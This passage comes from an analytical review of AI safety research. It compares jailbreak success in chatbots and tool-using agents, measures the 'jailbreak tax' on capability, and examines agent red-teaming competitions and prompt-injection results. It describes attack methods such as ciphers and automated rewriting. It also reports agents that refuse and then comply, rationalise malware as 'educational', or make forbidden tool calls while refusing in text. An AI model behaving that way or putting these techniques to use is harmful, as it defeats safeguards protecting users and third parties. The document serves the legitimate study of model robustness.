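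| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 44.1% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 43.1% | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 44.1% | 44.6% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 51.0% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

The average attack success rate fell from 42.2% to 27.6% after a harmless tool exchange, a drop of about a third. An attacker could avoid this effect by asking the harmful question first. A provider could try starting every conversation with such an exchange as a defence, but more than a quarter of the attacks would still succeed.

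### How much of the drop could be chance

If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 202].

For Qwen3-VL-235B, this gives a margin of 8.9 percentage points, which is smaller than the drop of 12.3. The drop is larger than the margin for every model except Llama-4-Scout, which fell by 6.9 points with a margin of about 9. Results for each question might narrow these margins, but Tian and colleagues published only totals.

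They also ran the tool condition five times on their own copy of Qwen3-VL-8B. The rates ranged from 17.3% to 24.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which they attribute to small numerical differences in the hardware. Answers that varied independently at random would produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the margins above probably cover most of this variation. If it were entirely additional to the error in those margins, and affected both conditions separately, the margin for Qwen3-VL-235B would grow to about 12 points, roughly the size of the drop.

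The agreement between models is stronger evidence than any single row. If the tool exchange made no difference, all seven rates would fall by chance in only one of 128 experiments, so the effect on these questions is very probably real.

It is less clear how serious the questions are. Of the 202 questions, 85 concern political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations or government decisions, where a "jailbreak" may be little more than advice without a warning. Tian and colleagues don't report success rates by category, so the drop could be concentrated in these categories.

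### What the controls rule out

The text-only turns had little effect, with average success rates of 41.7% and 42.6%. An earlier turn, even one about a harmful topic, is therefore not enough by itself to raise the success rate much.

Tian and colleagues kept the tool exchange with Qwen3-VL-235B but replaced the picture the tool returned. The success rate was 24.8% with a harmless picture, 26.2% with an unsafe-looking one and 25.7% with a blank or noisy one. These are all close to the original 23.8%, so the protection doesn't seem to depend on what the picture shows.

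But the text-only control removes the picture as well as the working tool exchange, so any earlier picture might protect the model. Tian and colleagues tested this by placing a Stable Diffusion picture in the conversation without a tool call. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate was 38.1% with a neutral picture and 35.6% with a harmful one. These rates are identical to those for the two text-only turns on the same model, which could be a coincidence or the same runs listed under two names. On EMU-3, an earlier picture raised the success rate from 72.4% to 79.2% or 83.9%. This is separate evidence that a picture alone doesn't protect a model, but EMU-3 couldn't run the tool condition.

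The controls also don't show whether the models became more cautious or more distracted. After a visual puzzle, a model might keep analysing pictures and never properly answer the question, which would also lower the attack success rate. Asking harmless questions after the same tool exchange would show whether the models still answered them well, but Tian and colleagues report no such test.

### The proposed shift inside the model

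At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Tian and colleagues averaged Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states separately for safe and unsafe answers and took the difference between the two averages as a "safety direction", u. The safety score of a hidden state h is u · h, and higher scores go with safer answers.

They propose that the tool exchange adds a shift, v, to the hidden state, which changes the score by u · v. If u · v is positive, fewer questions score below the threshold under which the model gives a harmful answer. Suppose the threshold is 0 and four questions score −3, −1, 1 and 2, so the first two get harmful answers. If the shift adds 1.5 to each score, the second question rises to 0.5 and no longer gets a harmful answer, but the first rises only to −1.5 and still does.

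Tian and colleagues prove that a positive shift can't raise the risk in this model, but the proof doesn't establish that tool use produces one. Their evidence for that is indirect:

- After the tool exchange, the safety score separated safe from unsafe answers better. The chance that a safe answer outscored an unsafe one (the AUC) was 0.942 at the best layer, compared with 0.850 without the exchange.
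- Safety directions calculated with six different returned pictures were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.983.
- Adding the baseline safety direction to the hidden states, with no tool exchange, cut the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.8%. Subtracting it after a tool exchange raised the rate from 24.8% to 31.7%.

Scores can separate better without moving towards safety, and Tian and colleagues give no direct measurement of u · v. The six directions come from runs on the same questions, which would make them similar anyway, and none comes from the text-only control. The interventions show that this direction affects the model's answers, but adding the direction from the tool condition to the baseline only lowered the success rate from 36.6% to 34.5%. Tian and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the state the model is already in. This may be right, but it makes the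 simple picture of one added shift less convincing.

### Browser agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used 100 harmful requests, each written in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for an agent with a web browser. For example, the chatbot has to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the agent has to write it to a particular address. The agents mostly worked on 40 imitation websites. A request counted as a success if the model attempted the harm, whether or not it finished.

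GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Among the other agents, the rate ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 and 11% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 also had the smallest increases from chatbot to agent.

Kumar and colleagues tested two possible causes of the rise. In one test, they gave the models the browser versions of the requests and a list of dummy tools, but no running agent. The models resisted about as well as the chatbots did. In the other, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, which noticeably weakened only Gemini's resistance. So neither a list of tools nor a long text explains the rise for GPT-4o, and rewording the requests for a browser probably doesn't either.

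Unlike the model in these tests, a running agent also gets instructions on how to act, sees the page change after each action and keeps a record of its earlier steps. A written refusal didn't end the run, so the agent had more chances to comply. In some runs, it refused several times and then did what the user had asked.

Those extra chances could account for much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues allowed up to ten steps in their jailbreak tests. If the same limit applied here and GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of complying at each step, it would comply at least once in 72% of ten-step runs, close to the observed 74%. This is only an illustration, because successive steps are unlikely to be independent. The chatbot got only one chance, so Kumar and colleagues would need to give it as many turns as the agent to separate the effect of extra chances from that of the browser.

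### Coding agents

In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write malicious programs, first directly and then through OpenHands, an agent that can edit and run files. The comparison covers only requests that openly state their purpose.

| Model | Without agent | With agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% |
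| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% |
| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.75% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.00% | 72.50% |

Saha and colleagues report that the agent raised the success rate 1.6-fold on average. This figure is the average of the seven ratios, so it gives a lot of weight to models with low starting rates. The average success rate rose 1.4-fold, from 31.4% to 44.8%. The agent results are consistent with a set of 80 requests, which would give margins of error of about 11 to 16 points. Four of the increases are larger than their margins, but those for o1 and Llama 3.1 70B are not.

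GPT-4.1's success rate instead fell by 19 points with the agent, because the agent often stopped to ask a question and, with nobody there to reply, wrote no code. The agent didn't make the model more cautious, since it agreed to about 35% of the requests, close to the model's success rate without it.

A pattern in the logs may explain why most of the other rates rose. The model would refuse, and the agent would automatically send a message telling it to continue. The model would then start planning, redescribe the request as an educational demonstration and eventually write the full program. Saha and colleagues attribute the increase to the whole loop of planning, tool use and self-correction. But the models without the agent never got that message, which alone might have overturned some of their refusals.

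The measured effect of adding an agent also depends partly on which agent software Saha and colleagues used. On the same openly malicious requests, GPT-4.1 succeeded 28.75% of the time in SWE-Agent, nearly twice its rate in OpenHands.

### Matched requests with a single tool call

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have no memory or planning module and do not run in a loop. The model gets a request and, in some conditions, a list of tools for finance, healthcare, education or law, and it can answer in text or call a tool. A program checks the calls against 20 rules, including one on requests for protected health data.

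They tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and two tool versions. Their main measure counts how many of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The first column below is the share of all requests that the model did not refuse in chat. The tool columns use ordinary wording.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, if refused in chat |
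| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column shows that a model that refuses a request in chat may still make unsafe tool calls. But it can't show whether tools make a model less safe overall, because it leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat but didn't carry out with tools. Across all requests, three of the five models made unsafe calls less often than they accepted the chat version, and only Qwen3-14B made them clearly more often. This comparison is rough because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and a model with tools can write something harmful without calling any of them.

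Gupta and colleagues also measured a refusal direction inside each model. In four of the five, the signal along it was weaker when tools were available, the opposite of the change that Tian and colleagues propose. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. It did so mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The direction is an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the tool versions also had different wording, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the tools.

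Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the Gap* (not the image study with the same main title) used a similar design with six models. Every model sometimes refused in text while making the forbidden tool call in the same response. This still happened 219 times with extra safety instructions.

### A tool that only reads

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a harmful request, the address of a relevant web page and a tool for reading it. The tool can only read the page, so the harm is in the text answer, as in Tian and colleagues' experiment. But here the model uses the tool for the harmful request itself.

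Averaged across models, 74.5% of the answers given after reading the page were harmful. This doesn't establish that reading the page made the models less safe, because a model is probably more likely to open the page when it is already willing to help. To find out, Nawal and colleagues would need to run the same requests with no tool available. Counting only the answers that follow a tool call is also misleading. Mistral 7B opened the page for 7.8% of requests, but gave harmful answers to another 59.5% without opening it.

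Nawal and colleagues also changed parts of each request one at a time. Replacing the phrase that named the harmful operation with a neutral one changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average. That is larger than the average effect of tools that either Tian and colleagues or Saha and colleagues found, so even small differences in wording could distort a comparison between chat and tool versions.

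Their training experiment is evidence that safety training in text can affect tool use. Teaching models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training method without stopping ordinary tool use, though some unsafe calls remained in all three.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Tian and colleagues' experiment differs from the agent studies most obviously in the purpose of the tool, but the agents also had more chances to comply, and the form of the harm and sometimes the wording changed as well. A better experiment would independently vary whether a harmless tool exchange comes first and whether the model has tools for the harmful request.

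| | No tools for the harmful request | Tools for the harmful request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier exchange | Ordinary chatbot | Ordinary agent |
| Harmless tool exchange first | Tian and colleagues' tool condition | Not tested in any of these studies |

If earlier tool use makes a model more cautious in general, attack success should fall from the top row to the bottom row in both columns. If it protects only text answers, success should fall only in the left column. If giving the model tools for the harmful request weakens refusals, success should be higher in the right column than in the left in both rows.

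The right column would need two versions, one with a tool that only looks things up and one with a tool that carries out the harmful act. A request to get a scam message to someone would work, because the model could either write the message in its answer or send it. Comparing the two versions would show whether the danger comes from using any tool for a harmful purpose or specifically from being able to act. Simulated tools like those in AgentHarm would be enough.

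The harmful request would have to be worded identically in every condition. Each model would need the same number of turns and the same messages telling it to continue, and the judge would have to see both the text and the tool calls. The experiment would also need harmless requests in the same formats, to distinguish caution from a failure to do the task. With about 350 requests per condition, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 30%.

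A chatbot without tools can't draw a picture, so the baseline for an image agent would be the image generator without the planner, with the same filters and number of attempts.

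## How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model then gets the task wrong. But it is hard to check whether a harmful answer is right, because few people know, for example, whether a weapon design would work. Researchers therefore put harmless questions with known answers through a jailbreak and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy in normal use. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

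jailbreak tax = 1 − (jailbroken accuracy / baseline accuracy).

If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and a jailbreak cuts that to 60%, the tax is 25%.

### Making a model refuse arithmetic

The measure comes from *The Jailbreak Tax* by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025). Models normally answer harmless questions without a jailbreak, so the researchers first had to make them refuse. They did this in three ways:

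- They told the model, in its standing instructions, not to answer questions on a topic such as maths or biology.
- They trained the model on examples of refusals on that topic.
- They reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse.

Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of grade-school maths problems when instructed to refuse them and 95.5% after being trained to do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Strange wording could make a problem harder, so Nikolić and colleagues also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and measured Claude's baseline accuracy on those.

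They then tried eight attacks. Adding an instruction to answer the questions did not reduce Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy, which shows that the instruction to refuse hadn't damaged its ability. Retraining the model to answer reduced accuracy only a little, as did filling the prompt with examples of an AI complying. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. One of these, PAIR, cut accuracy on grade-school maths by as much as 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss reached 26%, although PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers more than 99% of the time. Across attacks, the success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

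A loss of 92% is very large for a model that normally solves 94% of these problems. Some of it may occur because the rewritten prompt drops or changes a number, and the model correctly solves a different problem. That part of the loss would not reflect reduced ability. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model in TAP, and in a second version of PAIR, to leave the question unchanged. TAP still reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest maths problems. The attacker gets a worse answer whatever the cause, but could avoid losses from bad rewriting by rewriting more carefully.

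### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, measured how much ability newer models lose when jailbroken. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks that stand in for dangerous biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them disguise the text with a code or cipher.

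For the baseline and each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, and kept the best score. This imitates an attacker who adjusts the prompt to get the most out of the model.

The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, averaged over the 28 jailbreaks. The taxes are calculated from the published accuracies.

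| Model | Normal accuracy | Jailbroken accuracy | Tax on GPQA Diamond | Mean tax on all five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 23.7% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |

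For Haiku 4.5, the calculation on GPQA Diamond is 1 − 39.1/64.6, or 39.5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, it is 1 − 87.3/92.4, or 5.5%.

The mean tax falls with each row down the table, but Opus 4.6's is only slightly lower than Opus 4.5's without extra thinking time. Some of the trend therefore comes from added computation, which an attacker can often turn on.

The 7.7% average also depends heavily on one small benchmark, CloningScenarios, where the tax was 24.5%. On the other four, it averaged 3.5%. The CloningScenarios percentages are consistent with a set of 33 questions, which would make each question worth about three percentage points. With maximum thinking, normal accuracy on this benchmark rose from 75.8% to 97.0% and jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax rose because normal accuracy improved more, but the jailbroken model also became more capable, so it could be more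 dangerous despite the higher tax.

Multiple-choice questions probably understate how much ability a jailbroken model would lose on a request for instructions. GPQA Diamond gives four options, so a model that understood nothing and guessed would score about 25%. Haiku lost 64% of its accuracy above that level, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 8%. The options also reach the model in plain text even when the jailbreak disguises the question, which helps a model that has misread the question, and a request for instructions would not include such options.

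### Two ways of counting a missing answer

The two studies define the tax differently. Nikolić and colleagues calculate jailbroken accuracy only on questions where the jailbreak got an answer, while Zhu and colleagues calculate it on all questions. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, but under a jailbreak it answers only 50, 36 of them correctly. The first method gives an accuracy of 72% and a tax of 10%, while the second gives an accuracy of 36% and a tax of 55%.

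(Nikolić and colleagues' text also makes a correct answer part of the definition of a successful jailbreak, which would rule out a positive tax altogether. Their results make sense only if any answer in the required format counts.)

The first method measures the quality of the answers separately from the success rate, but it can leave few answers to judge. When the prompt was filled with examples, Llama 3.1 70B answered under 20% of the biology questions. The attack's low tax was therefore measured on fewer than 200 of the 1,000 questions, and those may have been easier than the rest. The second method counts any refusal as lost ability. Refusals should be less of a problem in Zhu and colleagues' experiment because the questions are harmless, but a model may still refuse a prompt that looks like an attack.

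### Whether better models pay a lower tax

Nikolić and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax stayed about as high in the larger models for most attacks. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in Claude.

The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks all use fixed templates. None uses a language model to rewrite the question, the kind of attack that reduced performance most in the earlier study. With a cipher, the model must decode the question before answering, and more capable models are better at this. In the answers Zhu and colleagues examined from three of the models, success at decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. But even a very capable model can't recover a number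 that a rewrite has removed. Testing rewriting attacks on the same Claude models would show whether this explanation is right.

Decoding can't fully explain the drop, because the jailbreak tax also fell for jailbreaks without ciphers. For those that Zhu and colleagues plot individually, the tax fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%.

### Reasoning or prompt length

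Zhu and colleagues report that jailbreaks reduce accuracy more on questions that need more reasoning. They measured how much reasoning was needed by subtracting the models' accuracy when forced to answer immediately from their normal accuracy with the best prompting method. The table compares this reasoning gap with the number of tokens a typical jailbreak adds to the prompt. The last column is the average over the six model set-ups.

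| Benchmark | Reasoning gap | Median tokens added | Mean tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP Bio | 1.1 points | 1,326 | 12.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 points | 1,297 | 11.6% |
| VCT Text | 7.5 points | 2,054 | 19.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 points | 15,837 | 24.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 points | 2,226 | 21.8% |

The tax is nearly twice as high on GPQA Diamond as on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors build up across steps. They did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because there are only five benchmarks.

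Prompt length fits the same data slightly better than the reasoning gap does. Ranking the benchmarks by tokens added gives the same order as ranking them by tax, while ranking them by reasoning gap gives a slightly different one. But with only five benchmarks, two of them almost tied, the table can't separate the two explanations. Nikolić and colleagues' results also count against a simple link between tax and difficulty, since PAIR and TAP had their highest tax on grade-school problems, the easiest maths in their study.

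Length also predicts which jailbreaks reduce a model's ability the most. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the rank correlation between tokens added and the tax was 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and only 0.41 on CloningScenarios, where almost every disguised prompt was already very long. The correlation held separately for the ciphers and for the other jailbreaks. Longer jailbreaks also tend to be more complicated, so length by itself may have little effect.

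A cap on prompt length would mostly block jailbreaks that already spoil the model's answers. A perplexity filter would not block these jailbreaks more often than others, because a jailbreak's perplexity did not predict how much ability the model lost.

### A first test on agents

All of these results come from single questions. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on an agent that does open-ended biology research by calling tools, passing work to other agents and writing up a final answer. The model was a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with any request, so refusals should have had little effect on the scores.

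Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. Across nine jailbreaks, each tested on 30 tasks, it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, which implies an average score of about 35%. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, depending on the jailbreak. For the same model, Zhu and colleagues put the loss on single questions at 8% to 15%.

They caution that the 40% figure doesn't describe an attack that would have succeeded in practice, because the agents followed the jailbreaks' instructions only part of the time and a real monitor would have flagged the rest of their work. They add that jailbreaks written for single questions can be adapted to agents in many ways, and a more skilled attacker might find one that preserves more ability.

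The small number of tasks is another reason, since with only 30 the margin of error on the baseline could be as large as 18 percentage points. If the true baseline were 50%, the same jailbroken scores would mean a loss of about 30%. That would still be well above the loss on single questions, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

A jailbreak may reduce an agent's ability more on longer tasks, because the agent has to cope with the jailbreak at every step and one mistake can ruin later work. But the loss probably depends on how much the jailbreak interferes with those steps. In AgentHarm, a fixed text at the start barely reduced the competence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tasks it didn't refuse.

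### Why the tax is a weak safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one in which testers try to get harmful answers past a model's safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. A high jailbreak tax would lower these grades and therefore the estimated risk.

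In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, and counted the likely loss of ability in jailbroken models as a further reduction in risk. Part of the evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Averaged over the questions, jailbroken answers that reached the pass mark earned 31% fewer marks than answers from an unrestricted model.

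That gap probably overstates how much ability jailbreaking removes. Participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, and Anthropic acknowledges that this likely explains much of the difference. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic also wrote that it was often unclear whether a jailbreak's effect on ability was minor.

Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that some jailbreaks cut accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, which Anthropic called concerning because attackers could probably find new methods that preserve more ability.

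Zhu and colleagues go further and recommend that safety cases for the most capable models should not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability. An attacker can choose the jailbreak, so an average over 28 of them is a poor guide to the one a competent attacker would use. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current safeguards. The models lost almost no ability on single questions under the strongest attack on the company's deployed classifiers.

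This recommendation needs less evidence than the general trend does. To show that the tax protects a system, a developer would have to show that every workable jailbreak greatly reduces the model's ability, so a single jailbreak that works and preserves most of that ability is enough to defeat the argument. The recommendation would therefore stand even if the tax did not fall with capability in other companies' models. The agent test leaves open the possibility that the tax protects more on long tasks, but it is too preliminary for a developer to depend on.

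A percentage loss also doesn't show how capable the model was to begin with. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6's average score under the jailbreaks was higher than Sonnet 4.5's score in normal use on all five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, an attacker would get 87.3% from a jailbroken Opus 4.6, compared with 64.6% from Haiku 4.5 in normal use.

A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 rates cybersecurity jailbreaks by how much they add to the tools attackers already have. Output quality also affects the score, which is lower if only some of the results work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. The jailbreak tax would be the same in both cases, because it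 only compares the jailbroken model with the same model before the jailbreak.

### Harmless questions as a stand-in

Both studies assume that a jailbreak lowers the quality of harmful answers about as much as that of harmless ones. The loss could be larger for harmful answers, because a model that no longer refuses a dangerous request outright may still give a vague or incomplete answer, which shouldn't happen with an ordinary biology question. On the other hand, an attacker can ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes, which these tests mostly don't allow.

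Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models that have had no safety training. Researchers could then compare jailbroken and unrestricted answers to the same harmful requests, in fields such as cybersecurity where they can check whether an answer works.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They expect the trend to hold for other model families, but a model from another company might handle ciphers differently.

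The answers in both studies were also text. To measure how much ability an image agent loses when jailbroken, researchers could send it harmless picture requests, both as written and through a jailbreak. People who don't know which pictures came through the jailbreak would then count the requested details in each one. Using the same agent for both sets would avoid the differences in style that complicate FID comparisons.

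## Attack competitions and developers' tests before release

Most of the experiments so far sent known attacks to agents that the researchers had set up. Outsiders who attack a current model or product can invent attacks that no test set contains. They also face the safeguards in use at the time, and their effort gives some idea of how much work an attack takes. But the organisers can't control who takes part, how skilled they are or how hard they try, so a low success rate could mean either that the system is safe or that few skilled attackers tried to break it.

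### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without knowing which model each agent used. The models were current, but the 44 scenarios used simulated tools instead of real products. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's data.

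Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. The organisers give an overall success rate of 12.7%, but that is per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation that the participants tried to cause.

The 62,000 successes include repeated uses of the same attacks, which some prizes encouraged by rewarding the number of successes. An automated judge made the first decision and human experts handled appeals. Participants had reason to appeal when the judge rejected a success but not when it accepted a failure, so the remaining errors probably inflate the total.

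The rules also make it hard to rank the models. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had had time to practise, and the organisers warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it.

### Attacks by users and attacks through outside material

The organisers call all of these attacks prompt injections, but the direct ones came from the agent's own user, so this report counts them as jailbreaks. The table gives the success rates per session.

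| Violation | Direct (jailbreak) | Indirect (prompt injection) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The competition's success rate for jailbreaks is therefore 5.7%, less than half the headline figure. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is widest for prohibited actions, where planted instructions succeeded almost nine times as often as users did. This may be because an agent has to read outside material to do its job, while a harmful request from a user is easier to recognise. But the two kinds of attack probably covered different mixes of scenarios, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own tests of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s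 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

None of the four categories covers forbidden pictures, so the competition gives no success rate for image agents.

### Re-using the winning attacks

After the competition, the organisers built a test set of 4,700 successful attacks, with up to five for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten.

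This steep rise applies to an attacker who already has a collection of working attacks. Every attack in the set had succeeded against at least one model and passed a second, stricter judge. The ten queries don't include the attempts participants made to find those attacks, which averaged 29 per success.

Many of the attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to transfer best, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One reusable message, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. The first success against a well-defended model may therefore take much more effort than later ones.

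More capable models, as measured by their scores on GPQA's science questions, were somewhat harder to attack on average, but capability was a poor guide to resistance. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant and made almost no difference to o3-mini. The data can't separate the effect of capability from that of each developer's safety training, because they cover about 20 models, several of them from the same developers.

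Some later models do far better on this test set. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% on one attempt and close to zero after 100. These results cover only a fixed set of old attacks.

### Success by number of attempts

Developers now break down some results by number of attempts in their system cards, the safety documents released with new models. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with press reports of Anthropic's results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers Opus 4.5, VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All the figures are for prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

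| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 | 15 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | – | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards on | – | – | – | – | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | – | – | 27.0% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan test | – | – | 8.5% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | – | – | 5.5% | – | – |
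| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | – | – | 2.0% | – | – |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten attempts but levels off well below it by 100, so some targets must be much harder to attack than others. Over a third withstood all 100 attempts.

The Opus 4.6 percentages are consistent with a set of only 14 scenarios. If so, attacks succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. The safeguards may well help, but a difference of three scenarios is weak evidence of how much. The setting mattered more, as the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards.

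The table doesn't support ranking OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because OpenAI's results come from 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026 and the Claude tests may have used a different selection. The comparison between OpenAI's two models is more reliable, but OpenAI describes only Astra as having its safeguards enabled, so part of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

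OpenAI also tested both models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. The success rate per query fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 44% for Sol and 3% for Astra, a fourteenfold reduction. On Gray Swan's attacks, the reduction was only about threefold. OpenAI trained Astra against this kind of automated attacker, so the larger gain may partly reflect familiarity with it. Gray Swan's test is probably a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attackers.

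### A hundred attempts, but a rate per attack

Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, but reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded rather than the chance that at least one of the 100 would succeed.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
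| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards clearly helped, whereas the earlier ones did little for Opus 4.5. But users can't infer from the 1.4% success rate how likely a persistent attacker is to get through. If each attack had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. But if all the successes came from one or two environments, the attacker would fail almost everywhere else. Reporting the share of environments in which any attack succeeded would distinguish between these cases.

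The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 later succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%.

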